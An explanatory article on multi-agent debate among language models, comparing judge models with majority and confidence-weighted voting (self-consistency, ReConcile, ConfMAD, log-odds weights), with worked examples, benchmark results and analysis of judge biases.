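# Multi-agent debate and weighted voting among language models in place of a judge model

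## What does a judge model do, and what could replace it?

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. Each participant is an agent, whether it is a different model or a separately prompted copy of the same one, and the agents whose answers count form a panel. The independent first answers are round 0, and each time all agents read and answer again is another round. If the panel doesn't reach consensus, the system needs a way to turn several answers into one. Many systems use a judge model, a separate model call that reads the candidate answers or the arguments and picks a winner. Others count the agents' answers, sometimes giving some agents more weight.

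### Calls, samples and votes

A model call is one request to a language model, which takes in a text and generates a reply. The model generates the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. A program that always picks the most probable token gets nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, so repeated calls produce different texts and sometimes different answers.

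Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its intermediate steps before its answer. Asked how many cars are in a parking lot that held 3 when 2 more arrive, the model first writes that there were 3, that 2 came, and that 3 + 2 = 5. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 such solutions to each problem from one model and kept the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct solutions tend to agree even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. This method, called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It needs answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays.

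Self-consistency uses a majority vote, in which every sample counts once. A weighted vote is the general case. If agent i gives the answer aᵢ and carries the weight wᵢ, the score of a candidate answer a is

S(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if agent i gave that answer and 0 otherwise. The answer with the highest score wins, and a majority vote is the case in which all weights equal 1.

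Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability the model had assigned to its text, adjusted for length. This got 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than the plain count, because the probabilities were nearly the same for all solutions to a problem. When they averaged the weights behind each answer instead of adding them, so that an answer's popularity no longer mattered, accuracy fell to 22.1%, which suggests that the earlier accuracy had come from the count. Weights can change a result only if they differ between voters, and they improve it only if the larger ones tend to go to right answers.

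### Three jobs with one name

"Judging" covers three tasks. In one of them, the judge model reads the transcript of a debate and chooses the final answer, which goes to the user.

A second task is scoring or ranking finished outputs. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a judge usually scores one output at a time against stated criteria, compares two outputs and names the better one, or works through a checklist. Developers use these grades to build leaderboards and control quality. An early paper on panels, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), proposed grading with several smaller models from different families, at less than a seventh of the cost of one large judge.

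Judges also supply training signals. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the highly rewarded ones. A judge model can provide the reward directly or provide preference labels, which mark the better of two outputs. A judge's errors do more harm here than in grading, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one countermeasure, in which developers also reward the judge for giving the same verdict when the two outputs swap places.

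Voting can most easily replace a judge model in the first job, because the agents have already produced answers to count. For grading and training, the panel has to vote on verdicts about output it did not produce, so each member is itself acting as a judge.

### Two origins of debate

Debate between AI systems began as a proposal for supervision. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) asked how people could train systems whose work they cannot check directly. It proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge needs to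 know only enough to settle the point where the argument stops, rather than everything about both places.

The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as a question for experiment. They also argued from complexity theory that a judge limited to polynomial-time computation (roughly, the problems a computer can solve quickly) could settle any question in the much larger class PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. In their own small test, agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

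In this design, the verdict is a training reward, and the trained agents can later answer without debating. Because human time is expensive, the proposal included a model that learns to predict the human's verdicts and replaces most of them. The judge is deliberately weaker than the debaters. A vote among the debaters would give the decision back to the systems being supervised, so looking for a replacement for the judge is of little use here. Experiments on this kind of debate have continued, with mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a gain in judge accuracy when only the debaters could read the story the question was about. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) summarizes other work and notes that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and that results were mixed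 otherwise.

In 2023 two groups used debate for a different purpose, to get better answers. Both used models that are now far out of date, so their figures are of historical interest only. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo and no judge. Each copy solved the problem alone, then saw the other copies' solutions and was asked to update its answer. On 100 GSM8K problems, a single copy got 77.0% right, a majority vote without discussion 81.0%, and two rounds of debate 85.0%. (The paper's illustrations label the independent answers round 1.) Each figure had a margin of about four points, so the test was too small to establish that debate beat the vote. The procedure relied on the copies converging on one answer. They almost always did, but nothing guaranteed it, and the shared answer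 was sometimes wrong. The paper includes majority voting only as a rival method. Later designs combine the two, taking a vote when discussion doesn't produce agreement.

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, kept a judge. They worried that a model reviewing its own answer tends to stick with it, so they assigned one debater to propose an answer and a second to disagree. After each exchange, the judge decided whether the debate had produced a correct solution and, if so, the debate ended. If the debate reached its limit of exchanges first, the judge extracted an answer from the transcript. On 200 arithmetic questions with a misleading intuitive answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with this debate. GPT-4 alone scored 51.0%, so using a better model still raised the score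 more than adding debate did.

Most later systems descend from one of these two designs. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, sort them into judge-based approaches and consensus-driven ones, which include majority voting. Their own protocol combines the two, since the agents vote and a supervisor model steps in only to break ties.

### Where a single judge goes wrong

A judge model gives a debate a definite end. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) points out that it also leaves the decision to a single model, so any flaw in that model affects every result.

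The best-documented flaw is position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because of its position in the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models in March and April 2026. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would choose each slot half the time, and measured how far each model was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, which chose one of the two slots about 69% of the time. Asking Qwen again would not expose the bias, because its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers had switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so these figures may not hold for those models in ordinary use.

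A model's position bias also varies by task. Norman and colleagues measured a modest 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on conversational answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found 908 comparisons in which its verdict changed when the two texts were swapped. In 794 of them it chose whichever text came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first. More accurate judges are generally less affected by order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a correlation of −0.957 between a judge's accuracy and how often its verdict flipped with the order, across eight judges on one dataset, though even the best judge showed some bias. A user can run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that flip, but this doubles the number of calls.

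Judges may also favour text from their own model. Liang and colleagues set GPT-4 against GPT-3.5-Turbo as debaters, with GPT-4 as judge. The GPT-4 debater won 136 to 52 as the opponent and 120 to 77 as the proposer, with the remaining debates tied. Liang and colleagues interpreted this as favouritism, but GPT-4 was also a much better model, so a fair judge might have produced similar scores.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing only answers of nearly equal quality. They counted how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in comparisons between other models' texts. Of 20 models, 8 favoured their own text, 9 disfavoured it and 3 were close to neutral. Scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude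 Sonnet 4.5. The term "self-preference" therefore doesn't fit nearly half of these models, though a judge that underrates its own work isn't neutral either. One weakness of the study is that the ratings used to establish equal quality came from two further judge models. Human graders agreed with the resulting classification of pairs in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

Judge models also differ widely in ability. Norman and colleagues tested them on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct verdicts, and measured agreement with those verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.271 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875. One leaderboard is not enough for choosing a judge, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on conversational preferences but second from last on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 weakens the case against judges because it combined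 the best JudgeBench score with a position bias of 0.004. A panel would have to improve on a judge like that rather than on the judges of 2023.

Adding more models does not fix every error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and argues that averaging cannot remove a mistake the judges share. By the same reasoning, voting cannot remove a mistake the agents share.

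### One question through four pipelines

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem about a treasure chest. It holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so there are 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in total. In their transcript, one agent first answered 225 because it guessed the number of rubies. After reading a correct solution, it answered 560 because it subtracted 35 a second time when counting emeralds. It reached 595 only after another exchange. The vote counts and confidences below are invented for illustration.

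With a single call, one model both solves the problem and decides the answer. It writes out its steps and reports a number, so if it makes the emerald mistake, the user gets 560.

In a vote over samples, the same model solves the problem five times and returns 595, 560, 595, 225 and 595. A program counts the answers and reports 595, which has three votes. No model reads the five answers together. If the model had made the emerald mistake in three of the five samples, the program would have reported 560.

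With candidates and a judge, three calls produce 595, 560 and 225, and a fourth call, the judge, reads all three solutions and picks one. The judge need not follow the majority. This helps when only one solution is right, because a capable judge can spot the double subtraction and choose 595. But a judge that makes the same mistake will pass over the correct answer, even if two of the three candidates reached it.

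In a debate with a weighted vote, three agents start with the answers 225, 595 and 560 and read each other's work. The first agent changes its answer to 560, as in the transcript, and the other two keep theirs. A majority vote would return 560. Suppose each agent also gives a confidence score, a number for how likely its answer is to be right, and the system uses these scores as weights. The agent with 595 gives 0.9, and the two with 560 give 0.5 and 0.3. The total weight is 0.9 for 595 and 0.8 for 560, so the system returns 595. ReConcile, a 2023 system that combines different models in one panel, follows this general plan.

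In this last pipeline, a fixed rule chooses the result from the agents' answers and weights, so poor weights can produce a wrong result. If the two mistaken agents had each stated 0.6, their total of 1.2 would have exceeded 0.9 and the system would have reported 560. The method therefore depends heavily on calibration, which is how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated agent is right in 80% of the cases in which it states 0.8.

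## How does a debate that ends in a weighted vote work?

In ReConcile, which Chen, Saha and Bansal introduced in 2023, three different models answer a question, discuss it for a few rounds if they disagree, and then choose an answer by a vote weighted by each model's confidence. It remains a reference design in later work. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives ReConcile's voting formula to show how confidence can change a debate's outcome.

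In most of the experiments, the panel consisted of ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo), Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Much better models have replaced all three, so the scores below are out of date. But the procedure is simple enough to follow in full, and its designers also tested its parts separately.

### From three first answers to one result

ReConcile works in three phases. In the first, called round 0, each of three agents receives the question and a few worked examples, with instructions to explain its reasoning step by step, give an answer and state its confidence as a number from 0.0 to 1.0.

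If the three answers match, the system returns that answer and stops. Otherwise the second phase, discussion, begins. Every agent receives a prompt with the previous round's results grouped by answer. Suppose the question is whether the tongue is part of a creature's head, and two agents answered no and one answered yes. The prompt gives the number of agents that answered no, with their explanations and confidences, then the same for yes. The prompt then instructs the agent to review these solutions, say which view it agrees or disagrees with and why, and give a new answer, explanation and confidence. All agents respond to the previous round, so none has the advantage of answering last.

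After each round, a program checks for consensus again. The discussion ends when all agents agree or the system reaches a preset limit on rounds. Most discussions ended early. Only 12% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and 9% of the questions on a test of reasoning about dates needed nine model calls, enough for each agent to answer three times.

In the third phase, the system computes the result from the agents' latest answers and confidences, without calling a model. If the agents have reached consensus, the vote returns their shared answer. The weights can affect the result only if the agents still disagree when the discussion reaches its limit.

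### Explanations that had changed an agent's answer

The worked examples in ReConcile's prompts are the most unusual part of its design. They are meant to show the agents what kind of explanation persuades the others. The examples come from questions with known answers and human-written explanations. For each agent, ReConcile uses four questions that the agent first got wrong and then got right after reading the explanation.

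The tongue question is one of them. ChatGPT first answered no, although it had listed the mouth among the parts of the head. The human explanation was that the tongue is inside the mouth and the mouth is part of the head. ChatGPT then answered yes.

An explanation qualifies if it moves the agent to the answer recorded in the dataset, and that answer is sometimes wrong. In one of the designers' published examples, the question is whether an astrologer would focus on the densest terrestrial planet for a Friday horoscope. Claude 2 first took that planet to be Earth and answered no. The human explanation said that astrologers associate Friday with Venus and that Venus is the densest terrestrial planet. Claude 2 then switched to yes, the dataset's answer. But Earth is denser than Venus (about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre against 5.2), so the explanation persuaded Claude 2 to give up a correct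 answer.

The examples also tended to make agents more confident. When asked whether ten gallons of seawater could crush a six-year-old, Bard answered yes with a confidence of 0.7 without the examples and 0.95 with them, but its reasoning had not improved. Without the examples, it compared the weight of the water, about 82 pounds, with the weight of a child, whereas with them it compared volumes and concluded that the child would probably drown, which doesn't answer the question. In ReConcile, an increase like this gives the agent a much heavier vote.

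### Turning confidence into weights

Language models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, so their confidence scores differ too little to work well as weights. The designers therefore converted each score p into a weight f(p), so that the weights are further apart than the scores.

| Stated confidence p | Weight f(p) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 or more, but below 1.0 | 0.8 |
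| 0.8 or more, but below 0.9 | 0.5 |
| above 0.6, but below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

In the general formula for a weighted vote, ReConcile sets wᵢ = f(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the confidence of agent i.

Take the tongue question again, with invented confidences. One agent answers yes at 1.0, and the other two answer no at 0.7 each.

| Voting rule | Score for yes | Score for no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
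| Majority vote | 1 | 2 | no |
| Raw confidence | 1.0 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | no |
| Recalibrated confidence | 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | yes |

Recalibration reverses the result because it cuts the weight of each 0.7 vote by more than half and leaves the 1.0 vote unchanged. With raw confidences, one agent can rarely outvote two, because any two agents that each state more than 0.5 total more than 1.0, the most a single agent can contribute.

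Because the weights change in steps, a small difference in stated confidence can also change the outcome. If the two agents had stated 0.8 instead of 0.7, each would have had a weight of 0.5 and the vote would have been a tie. If they had stated 0.9, they would have won by 1.6 to 1.0.

The same table applies to every agent, so it cannot correct for a model that consistently states higher confidence than the others. If Bard stated 0.95 on every question and Claude 2 stated 0.85, Bard's vote would always count for more, even on tests where Claude 2 was more accurate. Fitting a separate conversion to each model could fix this, but it would require many questions with known answers, and the method was designed to need only a few.

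They did find that recalibration reduced the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. This is limited support for the weights, because lowering all of an overconfident model's scores can bring them closer to its accuracy without separating its right answers from its wrong ones any better. The conversion changes how much a difference in confidence affects the weights, but it never gives a less confident agent more weight than a more confident one.

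### How ReConcile scored in 2023

The designers tested ReConcile on random samples of 100 questions from each of several tests. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and AQuA consists of algebra word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For debate without a judge, it shows the best of three panels, each of copies of one model.

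| Method | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, one call | 73.7 | 66.7 | 79.3 | 60.3 | 78.7 |
| Claude 2, one call with eight corrective explanations | 74.0 | 69.7 | 85.3 | 64.3 | 81.3 |
| Self-consistency, nine ChatGPT samples | 74.7 | 73.3 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| Debate with a judge | 69.7 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 57.3 | 67.7 |
| Debate without a judge, best panel | 71.3 | 68.3 | 83.0 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
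| ReConcile | 79.0 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 66.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4, one call | 75.6 | 73.3 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 89.0 |

On StrategyQA, ReConcile beat the best debate without a judge, which used three copies of Claude 2, by 7.7 points. It beat the debate with a judge by 9.3 points, but this doesn't establish that voting works better than judging, because the debate with a judge used a single model, while ReConcile combined three and also had the corrective explanations.

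ReConcile's lead over ordinary debate held on larger sets of questions. It scored 78.4% to debate's 71.4% on the full StrategyQA test set, and 84.5% to 72.4% on the full set of date questions.

ReConcile also improved the results of stronger panels. A panel that included GPT-4 scored 87.7% on StrategyQA, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4 alone. A debate among copies of GPT-4 scored 83.7%, so ordinary debate alone produced about two thirds of that improvement. On MATH, a test of competition problems, a panel of GPT-4, Claude 2 and DeepSeekMath (a small model specialized in mathematics) scored 58.3%, while DeepSeekMath alone scored 50.5%.

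On GSM8K, self-consistency with nine ChatGPT samples scored 85.7%, slightly more than ReConcile's 85.3%. A single call to Claude 2 with eight corrective explanations in its prompt also scored 85.3%.

ReConcile beat self-consistency on the other four tests, by as much as 16.4 points on the date questions. It usually made fewer calls than self-consistency's nine, so extra calls don't explain its lead. But the self-consistency samples came from ChatGPT, and Claude 2 was more accurate than ChatGPT on all five tests. On the date questions, a single Claude 2 call beat the nine ChatGPT samples by 8.4 points, about half of ReConcile's lead. Sampling the panel's best member nine times would have been a harder test. Chen, Yun and colleagues (2025) later made a similar comparison with newer models in *Skill-Based Mixture-of-Experts*. Five samples from the best model for each task averaged 58.7%, compared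 with 53.8% for ReConcile.

### Which parts of the system mattered

The designers removed one part at a time and repeated the StrategyQA test to measure what each contributed. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.2% when all three agents were ChatGPT, to 74.5% without the corrective explanations, and to 76.7% when the prompt listed the agents' responses without grouping them by answer. It fell least, to 77.7%, when they removed confidence and used a majority vote at the end.

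Further runs show how the score rises from an ordinary debate to the full system. Three copies of ChatGPT, debating by the method of Du and colleagues, scored 66.7%. Adding the corrective explanations raised this to 69.5%, and also adding ReConcile's grouping, confidence scores and weighted vote raised it to 72.2%. Replacing two of the copies with Bard and Claude 2 raised it to 79.0%.

Counted in this order, mixing the models accounts for 6.8 of the 12.3 points, and the explanations for 2.8. ReConcile's discussion format and vote together account for only 2.7. Another order would divide the gain differently because the parts affect one another. For example, the explanations added 4.5 points to the full system.

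Human explanations helped ReConcile much only if they had corrected an agent's answer. With explanations chosen at random, it scored 75.0%, barely above the 74.5% it scored with none. Two of the designers' examples suggest why the selected explanations helped. In one, without explanations, all three agents kept their first answers through every round and the panel stayed wrong. In the other, with explanations, Bard and Claude 2 both gave up wrong answers.

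These examples complicate comparisons with single models, which mostly answered without any. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ReConcile, run with ChatGPT, Bard and Gemini Pro, with Gemini Pro alone on three reasoning tests. Without a worked example in the prompt, ReConcile averaged 76.1% and Gemini Pro 74.4%. When both had one, ReConcile averaged 78.4% and Gemini Pro 78.6%, so the panel's advantage disappeared.

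The scores after each round on StrategyQA separate the effect of discussion from that of the vote.

| Round | ChatGPT | Bard | Claude 2 | Panel, by weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| 1 | 71.3 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 78.7 |

Between round 0 and round 2, the average agent gained about 5 points and the panel gained 4.7. The panel's lead over its average member was 2.2 points before any discussion and 1.8 points after round 2. Most of the improvement therefore came from agents changing wrong answers to right ones. A third round of discussion added nothing.

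### What can the weights have added?

On StrategyQA, the panel's weighted vote answered 79.0% of questions correctly, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote and 74.7% for taking the most confident agent's answer. Weighting the votes therefore added about two correct answers per 100 questions over a majority vote.

This gain seems to conflict with another of their results, that the panel reached consensus on every question by round 3. When all agents agree, every voting rule returns the same answer. The most likely explanation is that the designers compared the rules before the last round. The weighted vote's score in that comparison, 79.0% with a margin of 0.5, is identical to the panel's score after round 2. If some questions were still in dispute then, the gain consists of the few questions on which one confident agent outweighed two less confident ones and was right, minus any on which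 it was wrong.

Even the round 3 scores are incompatible with complete consensus. If the agents had agreed on every question, they and the panel would all have the same score, but the agents scored 77.0%, 76.7% and 77.0%, and the panel 78.7%. Three agents with the panel's score would have given a total of 236.1 correct answers per 100 questions, but these gave 230.7. When the panel gets a yes-or-no question right, at most two of its three agents can be wrong, so the shortfall of 5.4 means that the agents disagreed on at least 2.7 questions in 100. The designers may have measured consensus in separate runs. If agreement was nearly complete in these runs too, the weights could have affected the panel's answers to very few questions.

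Confidence scores could also help before the vote, since agents read one another's scores during the discussion. The results show no such benefit. With a majority vote, agents that never saw a confidence score reached 77.7%, while agents that had seen the scores reached 77.1% in the comparison of voting rules.

Confidence alone was a poor guide. Following the most confident agent scored 74.7%, lower than any of the three agents after round 2, so always following Bard would have worked better. With three agents and a yes-or-no question, weights can overrule the majority only when the lone dissenter is also the most confident agent. When that happens, the weighted vote and the highest-confidence rule choose the same answer, so the highest-confidence rule must have lost points where the lone agent was only slightly more confident than the others. Perhaps large differences in confidence are informative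 and small ones are misleading, but with so few questions this could easily be chance.

The designers' margins do not settle the matter. For the full system and the version without confidence, they overlap (79.0 ± 1.6 and 77.7 ± 1.3). They also reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same 100 questions, and a different 100 questions could have given another result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating the questions as a random sample and reporting the standard error. For 79 correct answers out of 100, this is

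√(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) ≈ 0.041,

or 4.1 points. Even that may be too small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars based on the central limit theorem, the usual method, tend to understate the uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Comparing two voting rules on the same questions removes part of this uncertainty, because the easy and hard cases are the same for both. But their scores still differ by only about two questions. If the weights overruled the majority twice and were right both times, two coin tosses would also get both right one time in four.

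ReConcile's designers also seem to have chosen the weights using the same questions they used to test the system. They tried four other conversion tables, along with raw confidence and a majority vote, on StrategyQA and GSM8K, and the chosen table's scores match ReConcile's main results. The scores ranged from 76% to 79% on StrategyQA and from 82% to 85% on GSM8K, where three of the four rejected tables did no better than the majority vote. A table picked as the best of several on the test questions will usually do somewhat worse on new ones.

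## Where do the weights come from, and when do they change the answer?

ReConcile tried several weight tables and kept one that worked. If voters err independently and their accuracies are known, probability theory gives the best weights. Panels of language models rarely meet either condition, so later systems estimate each agent's reliability from its confidence, its agreement with other agents or its behaviour in the debate.

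### The best weights for independent voters

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers. Suppose that each voter is right with the same probability p, that p is greater than one half, and that voters make mistakes independently. The majority of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three voters, 68.3% with five and about 98% with 101. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (2021), such results underlie the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions.

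Nitzan and Paroush considered voters of unequal ability in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm whose heads of production, marketing and personnel share a goal but differ in how well they judge the way to reach it. The best rule is a weighted vote in which a voter with accuracy pᵢ has the weight

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, proved the same result for independent voters and two answers that are equally likely beforehand. The weight, log(p/(1 − p)), is called the log-odds because p/(1 − p) is the odds that the voter is right. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. A yes from a voter with accuracy p multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and a no divides them by the same amount. Because the voters are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns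 the product into a sum, so the answer with the larger total weight is more probable. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

Two panels of three agents show when these weights matter.

| Accuracies | Weights | Majority vote | Best weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.20, 0.41, 0.41 | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.39, 0.85, 0.85 | 82.6% | 82.6% |

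In the panel with a 0.9 agent, the two weaker agents have a combined weight of 0.81, less than the strong agent's, so the weighted vote always follows the strong agent and is right 90% of the time. A majority vote does worse because the weaker agents sometimes outvote the strong agent when it is right. In the panel with a 0.8 agent, the two weaker agents have a combined weight of 1.69, more than the strong agent's 1.39. The weighted vote then always gives the same result as a majority vote, and both are more accurate than the strong agent alone. The strong agent would need an accuracy above 84.5% to outweigh the other two.

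With three agents and a yes-or-no question, the best fixed weights either reproduce the majority vote or follow one agent every time. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the general conditions under which a simple majority is the best rule. One such case is when all voters are equally accurate, so fixed weights cannot improve self-consistency, where every vote comes from the same model.

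Questions with more than two options need a different formula. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derived the best weight for K options:

wᵢ = ln((K − 1)pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

With four options, the 0.9 agent still outweighs two agreeing 0.6 agents, by 3.30 to 3.01. With five options they tie, and with six or more the two weaker agents win. The more wrong options there are, the less likely two independent agents are to make the same mistake, so their agreement is stronger evidence. This advantage shrinks if one wrong option is especially tempting, because agents that err will then often choose the same wrong answer.

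Weights can change more answers if they vary from question to question. A system can use an agent's confidence on the current question in the log-odds formula instead of its average accuracy. An agent at 0.9 then has a weight of 2.20 and outvotes two agents at 0.7. ReConcile's table happens to give a similar ratio, with a confidence of 0.9 weighted about 2.7 times as heavily as 0.7, compared with 2.6 times under the formula. The formula gives a stated confidence of 1.0 an infinite weight, so a system that uses it has to set a maximum.

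### What correlated errors do to the weights

Suppose that the two 0.7 agents in the second panel always give the same answer. They then always win the majority vote, which is now right only 70% of the time. Log-odds weights don't help, since the pair's combined weight of 1.69 still exceeds the 0.8 agent's 1.39. Both votes are now ten percentage points less accurate than the 0.8 agent alone. The pair provides only one agent's worth of evidence, so its combined weight should be 0.85.

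Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argued that real voters plainly violate the independence condition, and that this condition leads to the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Under weaker conditions, they proved that large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong. Language models have similar training data, make many of the same mistakes, and read one another's answers in a debate, so accuracy alone is not enough to set their weights.

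### Confidence, stated or read from token probabilities

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, built a system called ConfMAD to compare two kinds of confidence. In one version, each agent states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In the other, the system takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer. The second measure requires a provider that makes token probabilities available.

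Raw scores from different models are not on the same scale, so ConfMAD calibrates them. The method that worked most reliably was Platt scaling, which converts a raw score s into

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B)).

A and B are fitted to questions with known answers. Lin and Hooi set aside such questions from each test and ran only the first round on them, recording the agents' scores and whether their answers were right.

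They then paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. After answering independently, the two agents debated for two rounds and saw each other's confidence. The system returned the final answer of the more confident agent. With two agents, any weighted vote in which weight increases with confidence would give the same answer.

Calibration raised accuracy when GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 debated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The pair scored 80.5% without confidence scores, 80.1% with raw token probabilities and 83.5% after Platt scaling. After the first round of debate with raw scores, one agent was right, the other was wrong and their scores differed on 99 questions. The agent that was right had the higher score on only 27 of them. With Platt scaling, it had the higher score on 100 of 174 such questions.

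Across both pairs, four tests and both kinds of confidence, ConfMAD with Platt scaling scored 3.5 points higher on average than the same debate without confidence scores. Little of this gain came from using confidence to choose the final answer. If the system had picked an agent at random whenever the two disagreed, its expected score would have been the average of their final accuracies. Picking the more confident agent improved on that by only 0.6 points on average. The rest of the gain came from the agents' final answers, which were more accurate when the agents had seen confidence scores during the debate. ReConcile's tests showed no such benefit.

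ConfMAD also had trouble with pairs of unequal ability. On BIGGSM, a set of long arithmetic problems, Phi-4 alone scored 76.0%, and the best ConfMAD version with Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8%. Histogram binning, another calibration method, replaces each score with the share of correct answers among validation questions with similar scores. It lowered the pair's BIGGSM score from 70.8% to 67.5% when the agents stated their own confidence.

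*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) evaluated ConfMAD on smaller open models (3 to 32 billion parameters), using 30 pairings across five tests. It compared each system with the better single agent by F1, a score lowered by both missed answers and false alarms. ConfMAD gained 4.1 to 4.4 points on college-level MMLU questions but lost 2.8 to 7.9 points on the other four tests, which covered yes-or-no reading questions, stance detection and hate speech. Ordinary debate had almost the same gain and losses, so showing the agents calibrated confidence did not stop them from arguing each other out of right answers.

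The researchers' method reduced most of these losses by checking each change of answer. An agent's answer after the debate replaces its first answer only if its log-odds have risen by more than a fitted threshold. On the three tests where ordinary debate lost the most, this kept the system within one point of the better single agent. On MMLU, where ordinary debate gained 4.4 points, the method gained only 1.9 to 3.4.

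The same system also calculates a confidence for its final answer. If two agents agree and each has a confidence of 0.8, adding their log-odds gives 0.94. If one has 0.8 and the other disagrees with 0.6, subtracting gives 0.73 for the more confident agent's answer. These sums treat the agents as independent, and the resulting confidences were too high, so Elahi and colleagues multiplied the total log-odds by a factor fitted to labelled questions. The factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which would reduce the 0.94 to 0.86. The correction helps a user decide which answers to check, but it doesn't change which answer wins. The factor also shows how much evidence the agents had in common.

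Agreement among repeated samples can also measure confidence, without labelled questions. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) sampled the small model Qwen3-1.7B 128 times per question and divided the samples into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted for its most common answer. Groups whose samples agreed kept most of their voting weight, while divided groups passed more of theirs to groups with similar reasoning. This scored 42.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the groups. Some of the gain may only restore information lost in the grouping, since the majority vote counts a group split five to three as much as a unanimous one. A vote over all 128 samples would have been a better comparison.

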